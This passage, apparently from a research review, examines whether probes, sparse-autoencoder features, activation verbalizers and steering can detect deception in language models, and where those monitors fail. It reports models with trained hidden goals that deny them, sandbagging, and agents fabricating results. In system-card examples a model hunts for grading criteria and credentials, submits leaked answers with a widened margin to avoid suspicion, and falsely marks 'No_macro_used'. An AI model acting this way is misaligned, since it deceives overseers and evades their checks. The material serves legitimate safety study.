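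A monitoring system also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 gives no false alarms but misses one lie in three. Researchers often set the threshold so that only 1% of honest answers raise an alarm, and report the share of lies caught. Another measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm. Unlike the AUROC, both measures depend on the threshold.

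### An example of aliasing

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(f, i)$, where $f$ is 1 if the model takes its statement to be false and 0 otherwise, and $i$ is 1 if its prompt told it to deceive and 0 otherwise. A researcher collects honest answers, which are all at (0, 0), and instructed lies, which are all at (1, 1).

A probe that reads only $f$ is perfect on these data, and so is a probe that reads only $i$. Ordinary training would produce neither. Weights of 4 and 4 separate the examples exactly as well as weights of 8 and 0, but the penalty is $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$ for the even split and $8^2 = 64$ for the other, so training prefers the even split. With $b = -4$, the three probes give these scores:

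| Case | $(f, i)$ | Probe that reads $f$ | Probe that reads $i$ | Probe with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Instructed lie | (1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Uninstructed lie | (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| True statement under an instruction to deceive | (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The probes give different results on uninstructed lies, the case that matters most. The equal-weights probe scores every uninstructed lie above every honest answer, which gives an AUROC of 1, but with an alarm threshold of 0.9 it catches none of the lies.

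This problem is called aliasing: two properties always occur together in the data, so we can't tell which one a probe detects. A few uninstructed lies would help separate lying from being instructed to lie, but more examples with both properties or neither would not. The same problem can arise with any two of the five candidate contents discussed earlier: that a statement is false, that the model's instructions are to deceive, that a character is deceiving someone, that raters would disapprove, and that the listener will be misled.

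### From truth probes to deception probes

Researchers trained the early probes to detect whether statements were true. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences. Burns and colleagues instead looked for a direction that gives consistent scores to a sentence and its negation, but Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that directions for arbitrary properties can also meet that condition.

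In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect strategic deception. They took true scientific statements and placed each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe had no false statements to learn from. In terms of the example, it learned to separate (0, 0) from (0, 1). It still did well on scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to, and its AUROC across the tests was between 0.96 and 0.999.

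The reported share of lies caught was less reliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of each response's average score. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of the lies in a role-playing test.

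The probe's success on insider trading is good evidence that it responds to more than an instruction to deceive. We can't tell from this result which of the other contents it picks up, because a trader who lies about a tip says something false, misleads the manager, and does something raters would dislike, all at once.

### When a probe ranks the truth backwards

A truth probe sometimes scores far below 0.5 on a model that has learned to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that aliasing can produce such a score, so the score alone doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

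Jayabahu's experiment uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A code that changes on every trial assigns a letter to each answer, so the model can't succeed by always giving the same letter.

Now train a probe on ally trials to predict the bit. On these trials, the true bit is always the answer that the model is supposed to give, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. On rival trials the two are opposites, and any ranking that is right about one is wrong about the other. For a probe trained only on allies, the scores on rival trials therefore satisfy

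$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{true bit}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that they still contained this information.

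The better probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a developer who has never caught the model lying wouldn't have. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only have detected a copy of it. To check this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying. However, the models in this version lied to rivals much less reliably.

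Retraining a probe can also create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a fifteenth wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both the retrained probe and the fixed probe were perfect on allies, but on rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Jayabahu also cites a study of about 2,000 deception probes in which the choice of training prompts accounted for 71% of the variation in AUROC.

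None of the five candidate contents can explain the perfect score on Gemma. The model lied on every rival trial, so "this is false", "this will mislead the listener" and the others were equally true whether the bit was 0 or 1. A direction for any of them would not have helped predict the bit. The probe found the fact that the model was lying about, which a speaker needs for an honest answer as well as for a lie.

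### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models that were playing a part. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as the usual assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if it suited the character. The researchers chose this definition for the sake of safety, since a user can come away with the same false belief either way.

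At first, most of the probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe scores two answers: "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones.

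| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
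| Plain true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The top row shows results for the method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used on true statements. The probe's score falls to about chance when both answers follow the same prompt, as we would expect if the probe mainly responds to what the prompt tells the model to be.

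The probes scored near 0.1 on the formatting test, which means they regularly treated "(13)" as the less honest answer. A probe for falsehood would have scored 1, and one that detected only instructions to deceive would have scored 0.5, because nobody told the model to deceive. The probes seem to respond to disobedience, which was not one of the five candidates. The closest candidate is "raters would disapprove of this", because raters mark down answers that ignore instructions. The only earlier probe to score above 0.5 on this test ranked answers backwards on several of the others.

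The bottom row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves. Its training data include prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer, so lying no longer always coincides with disobeying. The probe's success rules out "my instructions are to deceive" as the whole explanation and shows that the probe doesn't just follow the character's beliefs. These tests still can't show whether the probe detects "this is false" or "this will mislead the listener", because the false answers in them would also mislead anyone who trusted them.

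The researchers designed this probe with the confusions they tested for in mind, so its perfect score on formatting isn't surprising. There may be other confusions they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their special tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

The most direct way to break the alias in the (1, 1) example is to test a probe on lies the model was not instructed to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) did this with probes on two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In each scenario, a user asks about something awkward that the model knows. For example, a logistics assistant knows that its checkpoint let explosives through, and a religious leader asks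 it whether his donation shipments are safe.

The probe for the larger model had an overall AUROC of 0.98. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses, about 4%, were spontaneous. A probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly and merely guessed about the spontaneous ones would score almost the same:

$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.98$$

The researchers therefore looked at instructed and spontaneous lies separately. They compared each deceptive response with a truthful response to the same scenario, so that differences in how tempting the scenarios were couldn't inflate a probe's results. For instructed lies, the probes scored the deceptive response higher 90% to 100% of the time. For spontaneous lies, they did so 54% and 61% of the time on the smaller model and 53% and 72% on the larger one, depending on the training data. At the threshold used, the probes flagged 9% of the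 spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

The probes probably did worse on spontaneous lies because these were less blatant than the instructed ones, not because the probes had learned to detect the instruction. One of the training sets pairs truthful and deceptive replies to identical prompts, so a probe trained on it can't learn to rely on an instruction that both replies share. That probe also did little better than chance on spontaneous lies. The spontaneous lies misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some were hardly lies at all. In the shipments case, the supposedly deceptive reply disclosed the explosives in almost the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gave both a score of 0.09.

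If the labels are right, these results count against the idea that the probes pick up "this will mislead the listener", because a probe for that should catch misleading omissions as well as flat falsehoods. The probes could still be picking up "this is false", since a probe for falsehood would catch the blatant lies and miss replies that contain few false sentences, which is roughly what happened.

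Luikham found much better transfer between the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B, and it was better in one direction than the other:

| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

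The directions from the two settings also overlapped. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. So the model seems to do something similar in both settings, but also much that differs.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect the obvious ones. Alternatively, the spontaneous examples may have had noisier labels, because a judge model assigned them by reading each answer, and that noise may have kept the probe from relying on details of one setting.

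The probe trained on spontaneous cases can't have learned to detect an instruction to deceive, because its training data contained none. It probably doesn't detect only falsehood either, since some of its examples deceived by leaving things out. It could be detecting the model's representation that the answer will mislead the listener, that raters would disapprove of it, or just that it leaves part of the question unanswered.

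Luikham didn't pair responses to the same scenario, which may explain part of the difference from the near-chance results. Without pairing, a probe might do well by recognising the scenarios in which the model tends to deceive. But when Luikham trained and tested a probe at the end of the prompt, before the spontaneous answers began, its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. A linear probe apparently couldn't predict deception from the scenario alone.

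A probe trained to sort instructed answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it got nearly all the honest answers right. Its ability to distinguish types of deception therefore depended heavily on whether the deception was instructed or spontaneous.

### Catching lies with few false alarms

The probes in *AgentDecept* show how far apart a good ranking and a useful alarm can be. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 37 transcripts in which Gemini agents had made false claims and 295 without such claims. The AUROC was 0.979. The share of false reports that the probe caught depended on the false-alarm rate:

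| False alarms, per honest turn | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

These percentages are rough because there were only 37 cases. Still, it is clear that most of the false reports scored higher than most of the honest text, though not higher than the highest-scoring 1% of it.

The false-alarm rates also apply to single turns, so the rates for whole runs are higher. The agents in the study took 16 turns on average. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 1% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$ of honest runs, and a rate of 5% would mean at least one in 56% of them. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the true figures would be lower. A company that runs a million honest tasks a day would still have far too many alarms to investigate by hand.

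The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as the model processed transcripts from other agents. It could well be detecting "this character is deceiving someone", where the character is the agent. "This is false" also fits well, because the transcript usually contains the evidence against the agent's report. The probe is unlikely to be detecting "my instructions are to deceive", because the transcripts were not the model's own and no task included an instruction to lie.

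### Models with hidden goals

The most demanding tests use models that researchers have trained to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One assumes that every user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when it translates "I was very pleased" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, the model states that it does know, which is some evidence that the denial is a lie.

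Probes that had worked on instructed lies did badly here. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill method and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe applied to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so their scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the thresholds no longer suited the new cases.

The researchers then put the secret about gender into the prompt of an ordinary model instead of training it in. The follow-up probe's score recovered to 0.85, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe stayed at chance. The follow-up probe may therefore depend partly on having the instruction in the prompt. Or the extra training may have changed how the model stores information.

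In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same kind of model by training probes on about 153,000 transcripts. The lies in these are mostly contextual falsehoods, statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. For example, an assistant answers a question honestly or dishonestly, the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The researchers included all four combinations and labelled each transcript by whether the final reply was false. If the assistant lies and then admits it, the transcript counts as honest, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only the earlier lie or only the word "Yes".

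Their best probes are also more powerful than a linear one. The probe that they used on the hidden-goal models is a small neural network that reads six layers at every position in the last exchange. The researchers asked eight models about their own hidden goals and about goals they didn't have, and removed the written reasoning before applying the probe. The AUROC for separating false denials from honest ones was as follows:

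| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight models | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Secretly assumes the user is male | 0.83 |
| Secretly assumes the user is female | 0.81 |
| Deliberately does badly at maths | 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that a probe can detect more than the wording of a lie, because the same denial can be honest from one model and false from another, and the probe usually told them apart. No prompt told the models to deceive, so the probe probably isn't detecting "my instructions are to deceive". The obvious candidate is "this is false", but a false denial would also mislead the person asking, so the probe could instead be detecting "this will mislead the listener".

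The probes also did well on false statements that nobody had deliberately created. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects, and the probes separated their false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In this test, though, the false and truthful answers were worded differently, so the probes might have responded partly to the style of official statements.

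The hidden-goal results are limited in two ways. The researchers kept only the lies that another model could recognise from the written reasoning, which probably removed the hardest cases. A much simpler method also did equally well. It asks the model, after the denial, whether it responded truthfully, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

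The probe's failure on the maths model may mean that it missed a lie, or that the model didn't believe it had the hidden goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation. They point out that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model doing badly on purpose, which would remind the model of what it does. But the example also turns the denial into a contextual falsehood, which the probe had learned to detect. The improvement would therefore be just as likely if the model had known about its goal from the start and the probe had missed the lie.

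Results for another of the eight models raise the question of whose beliefs a probe detects. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When free users asked the same question, the model gave the same denial, but the probe caught only 2% of these denials.

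Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. The definition that von Klinski and colleagues use requires a probe to track the default assistant's beliefs whatever persona the model adopts, but the Bird Labs probe seems to track whichever persona is active. Anyone who tested this model only as a free user would probably conclude that it had no hidden goal.

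## What do labelled features and steering experiments add?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it might find a state that nobody thought to look for. But its features come out as numbered directions, and someone has to name them. A name like "strategic manipulation" is a guess about what the feature represents, though it can look like a measurement.

### How a feature gets its name

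Templeton and colleagues named features after the texts that activated them most strongly, then checked some of the names in two ways. First, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each name fitted about 1,000 of the feature's activations. Nearly all strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from references to the bridge, while weak ones also came from other San Francisco landmarks. Second, the researchers changed each feature's strength to see whether the studied model's output changed to match the name.

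They found it harder to measure whether a feature is active whenever the thing it is named after is present. A "deception" feature can fit its name well when it is active and still miss most deception. Suppose it is active in 100 passages, 95 of which involve deception, and the collection contains 1,000 deceptive passages. The feature misses 905 of them, so its inactivity is very weak evidence that a passage does not involve deception.

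Even a name that predicts a feature's activations well can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated the naming: a name can predict well by describing only something correlated with what the direction does. The top texts for a feature named "strategic manipulation" might all show someone looking for an advantage by indirect means, which often involves manipulating somebody. The name "looking for an advantage" would then predict those texts just as well. A name is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature represents, and researchers can test it only on cases where rival names predict different activations. (The feature itself may also be missing from an autoencoder trained with another random seed.) The method in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) names features from their directions,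 without any activating texts, but its names need the same testing.

### Features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used named features on a large scale in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The researchers studied early versions of the model. They began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples and used them to find features that matched each concept. The monitoring then worked as follows:

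1. The researchers sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded how active the features became in each one.
2. They flagged a transcript if its highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
3. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters.
4. They discarded clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.
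5. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

Step 2 would flag some transcripts from any model. If 10,000 transcripts resemble the reference set, about 100 will pass the threshold for a given feature, even if the model behaved perfectly in all of them.

Step 4 was necessary because the features also activate when the model reads about a behaviour or when the behaviour appears in fiction. Someone therefore has to read the transcript to find out whether the model is engaging in the behaviour itself.

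In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. It hadn't yet told anyone anything, so the feature could equally represent looking for an unfair advantage.

In another episode, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. A bug in the training environment had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying the files. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic worries that training on such episodes could encourage other kinds of misbehaviour, because the model would learn to get around a limit while representing this as morally wrong.

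The activation alone can't show that. The feature might represent guilt, but it might also represent falling short of what someone asked for, or expecting an objection. All three are common in confessions and apologies. One way to check would be to repeat the scenario with the tool still missing, but give the model permission to empty the files. If the feature stayed active, "morally wrong" would be a poor description of it. Whatever the feature represents, this is not an example of deception, because the model emptied the files openly.

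A rarer case looks much more like deception. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the breadth was accidental. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight", and features for avoiding suspicion were active while it did this.

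The wider margin is hard to explain except as an attempt to affect what a reader would believe. But most of the evidence for this comes from the text, because the model wrote out its reasoning. A feature that represents only the topic of suspicion would also have been active at that point. The features are more informative about the original search, where the text alone can't show whether the model was looking for the answer.

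### One feature with opposite effects

Researchers can test a feature's label by steering, which means turning the feature up or down and watching what the model does. In one transcript, Mythos Preview needed credentials to finish a coding task and searched for some it had not been given. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Turning this feature up made the model search much less, often because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. If the feature were an intention to do something risky, turning it up should have led to more searching. Turning it down also reduced the searching, but because the model never considered looking for credentials and tried to do the task by ordinary means.

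In some other settings, Anthropic found that turning such a feature up moderately made the misbehaviour more common, but turning it up further led to refusals. The table compares these results with those expected under three possible roles for the feature.

| What the feature might be | Effect of turning it down | Effect of turning it up moderately | Effect of turning it up strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
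| An intention to do the risky thing | Less misbehaviour | More | Even more |
| A warning against it | More misbehaviour | Less | Even less |
| The idea of a risky action | Less, because the idea rarely comes up | More or less, depending on whether the model refuses | Less, because the model sees the risk and refuses |
| **Reported results** | **Less, in the credentials case** | **More in some settings, less in others** | **Less** |

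The third row fits best. To misbehave in this way, a model must think of the action and then go ahead with it. Suppose moderate steering raises the chance of thinking of it from 40% to 70%, but lowers the chance of then going ahead from 90% to 80%. The chance of misbehaviour rises from 36% to 56%. If stronger steering changes the two chances to 95% and 10%, the chance of misbehaviour falls to 9.5%. A single state with a single content can therefore increase misbehaviour under moderate steering and reduce it under stronger steering.

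Anthropic similarly proposes that the feature encodes both the risky action and a negative connotation, which triggers refusal at high strength. To support this, Anthropic compared the feature with directions for emotions, and the ten most similar were all negative and agitated, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But the similarity was weak, with a cosine of only 0.13 for the closest three.

We therefore can't tell, just from knowing that a feature is about risky code, whether it belongs to a plan or to a reason for refusing. The same would be true of a feature for deception. It could be correctly labelled even if turning it up made a model confess, and a model that lied when it was turned up would not show that the feature was more than the idea of lying. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a steering result for one version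 of a model may not hold for the next.

### Translating activations into English

The system card also uses an activation verbalizer, a language model that takes a single activation as input and writes a short description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains one. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training reduces the difference between the activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

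$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable English, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of texts that Claude has written, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished pairs recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are reusable shortcuts in a script. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used" to true. The verbalizer described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

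Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in another case, where Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer itself, so they concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. This supports their reading better than the lack of earlier references to deception does, because a verbalizer can miss things. In one test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

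Verbalizers also make things up. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's themes were plausible and 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend trusting recurring themes more than individual claims. They also warn that a verbalizer may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a phrase back to a particular part of the activation. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model believes or plans this way.

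Šekrst and Geld object that training rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for being true. If a witness says "the man in the red hat, who is planning a robbery", we can find the man by his hat even if he is planning no robbery. Similarly, "a trick to mislead the grader" could help the reconstructor find the right activation just because it mentions a grader.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this objection. The researchers trained a verbalizer for a small Qwen model, starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the pair recovered 68% of the variation, almost as much as the 70% for a normally trained pair, yet 99.3% of the verbalizer's claims were implausible. Even the normally trained verbalizer's claims were plausible only 7.6% of the time. Anthropic's verbalizers do far better than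 that, but their good reconstructions don't guarantee that their descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that when a verbalizer and another kind of activation reader described the same activation, they shared only a minority of their concepts.

Anthropic treats a concept's repeated appearance in the descriptions as solid evidence that the activations represent it. That may be fair for "grader", but showing that the false line in the script was meant as a trick requires more evidence. Any reader of the script might suspect a trick, and the verbalizer, itself a language model, could have drawn the same conclusion without finding that intent in the activation.

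### Steering an agent away from a false report

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to detect deception before it happened. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent could report the problem, or cover it up by guessing or making up a file. Nobody told it to deceive. They used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half of them honest and half deceptive. In each run they identified the decisive step, the first that revealed how the run would turn out, and used only activations from before that step.

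Their detector averages these activations and compares the result with stored examples from honest and deceptive runs. Its AUROC was 0.894, and 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven steps before the decisive one. These two figures may not describe the same runs, because only long runs have seven steps to leave out. When the researchers instead applied the detectors from the start of a run, the average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, about the same as guessing, and 0.80 after ten.

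They then subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest runs to get a direction for steering. They steered only the runs that the detector flagged:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 (56%) | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 (27%) | 0 |

Overall, honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%. But pushing the activations towards honesty also turned 13 of the 48 honest runs (27%) deceptive. An agent's run has many steps, and even a meaningless disturbance early on could change how it ends. If such a disturbance flipped 27% of runs in either direction, it would have turned about 58 of the 216 deceptive runs honest. This estimate is very rough because there were so few honest runs. Li and colleagues don't report results for a random direction of the same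 strength, which would have been a proper comparison. They also chose the steering strength that worked best on the test runs themselves, so the effect might be smaller on new runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolving internal process that researchers can detect before the agent acts on it. They also caution that their labels record behaviour, so the signals predict a deceptive outcome but aren't direct evidence of an intent to deceive. States other than an intent to deceive could predict the same outcome.

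One possibility is a state that tracks trouble with the task. Every task contained an obstacle, so the presence of trouble couldn't separate honest runs from deceptive ones, but the amount might. If an agent tends to make something up after many failed attempts, a state that tracks failures would predict false reports, and the prediction would improve as failures accumulated, as it did in the experiment. Steering against that state might make the agent behave as if less had gone wrong, giving it less reason to make something up.

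The direction could also mark whether the agent has noticed the obstacle. An agent that has lost track of a failed download may report success by mistake. Steering it towards the honest runs would then remind it of the failure, and it would report the failure even though it had never intended to hide it. Or the direction could mark a general tendency to produce a finished result instead of stopping to ask for help.

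An early signal counts against the intention reading, because an agent can't plan to hide a failure it hasn't met yet. Researchers could look only at activations from after each agent first met the obstacle. They could also compare runs that had the same number of failed attempts but ended differently. If the detector could no longer separate those runs, it was probably tracking difficulty with the task rather than an intention to deceive. A second detector that read only the transcript would show whether the activations added any information, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison either.

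### Deception features that stayed silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features whose automatic labels already mentioned deception. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a side that will lose unless he gets elected. A model received the leader's role and a made-up record of earlier rounds, and the other players then asked which side it was on. All 38 models tested lied at least once, but the prompt had told them to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies were hardly spontaneous.

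The researchers first checked which features were active in deceptive replies, using public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The labels might be wrong, or the features might respond to deception as a topic. A player who says "I am a Liberal" isn't talking about betrayal, even if the statement is a lie. Either way, a monitoring system that relied on the deception labels would have missed most of the lies.

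The steering test used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game about snails and slugs. It adjusted more than 100 features, many of them with labels about deception or lying. The leader of the slugs still claimed to be a snail when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was turned all the way down, and also when it was turned all the way up. Steering did work for simpler subjects, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

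Most of the features with labels about deception had no effect on honesty, but there were a few exceptions. Turning down three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have. The oddest result came from a feature with a label about grammar, "Articles and linking words in formal declarations". Turning it up had a large effect on honesty, making the model produce guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

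These results are good evidence against trusting automatic labels, but they don't show that the model had no internal state for deception. The researchers ran few trials and picked the features by hand. If several mechanisms can produce the same lie, turning down one of them might not prevent it. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the features behind the lie may be so closely tied to the model's ability to play the game that removing them would disrupt its play as well as its lying.

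Ignoring the labels worked better. In a set of 149 insider-trading prompts, overall patterns of feature activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. However, the most distinctive features had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the patterns may only reflect that one group of responses contained trading orders. The comparison also concerned making an illegal trade, which is different from lying about it.

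### What steering can rule out

Steering can provide strong evidence when it produces a specific result that researchers predicted. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be very unlikely if the Texas feature represented only "a large American state".

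Most steering experiments on deception have a vaguer outcome, such as fewer false reports, which many different states could cause. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took a verbalizer's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two versions. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a random change to its activations, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. The researchers took the result as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output.

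A state can affect behaviour unrelated to its content. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with directions for emotions in situations where it might take a destructive action, such as deleting files without being asked. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made such actions more common, apparently because the model spent less time deliberating, while directions for frustration and paranoia made them less common. The increase doesn't show that the "relaxed" direction represents an intention to delete files. Similarly, a direction that made an agent check its work more carefully could reduce false reports without representing honesty or deception.

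A steering experiment with a random control can therefore show that a direction influences the behaviour more than a random direction does. It can also count against particular roles for the direction, as it did when turning up "unsafe and risky code" led to refusals. But an intention to deceive has to be aimed at what a listener will believe, and a change in the number of lies doesn't show that aim. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would copy the Texas experiment. Researchers would find the state in which the email agent represents what its user is likely to believe, and change it from "will accept the report" to "suspects that nothing was deleted". If the agent then added invented details to win the user over, and dropped them when the original state was restored, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as trouble with the task.

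## Can experiments tell intent to deceive from role-play, changed belief and habit?

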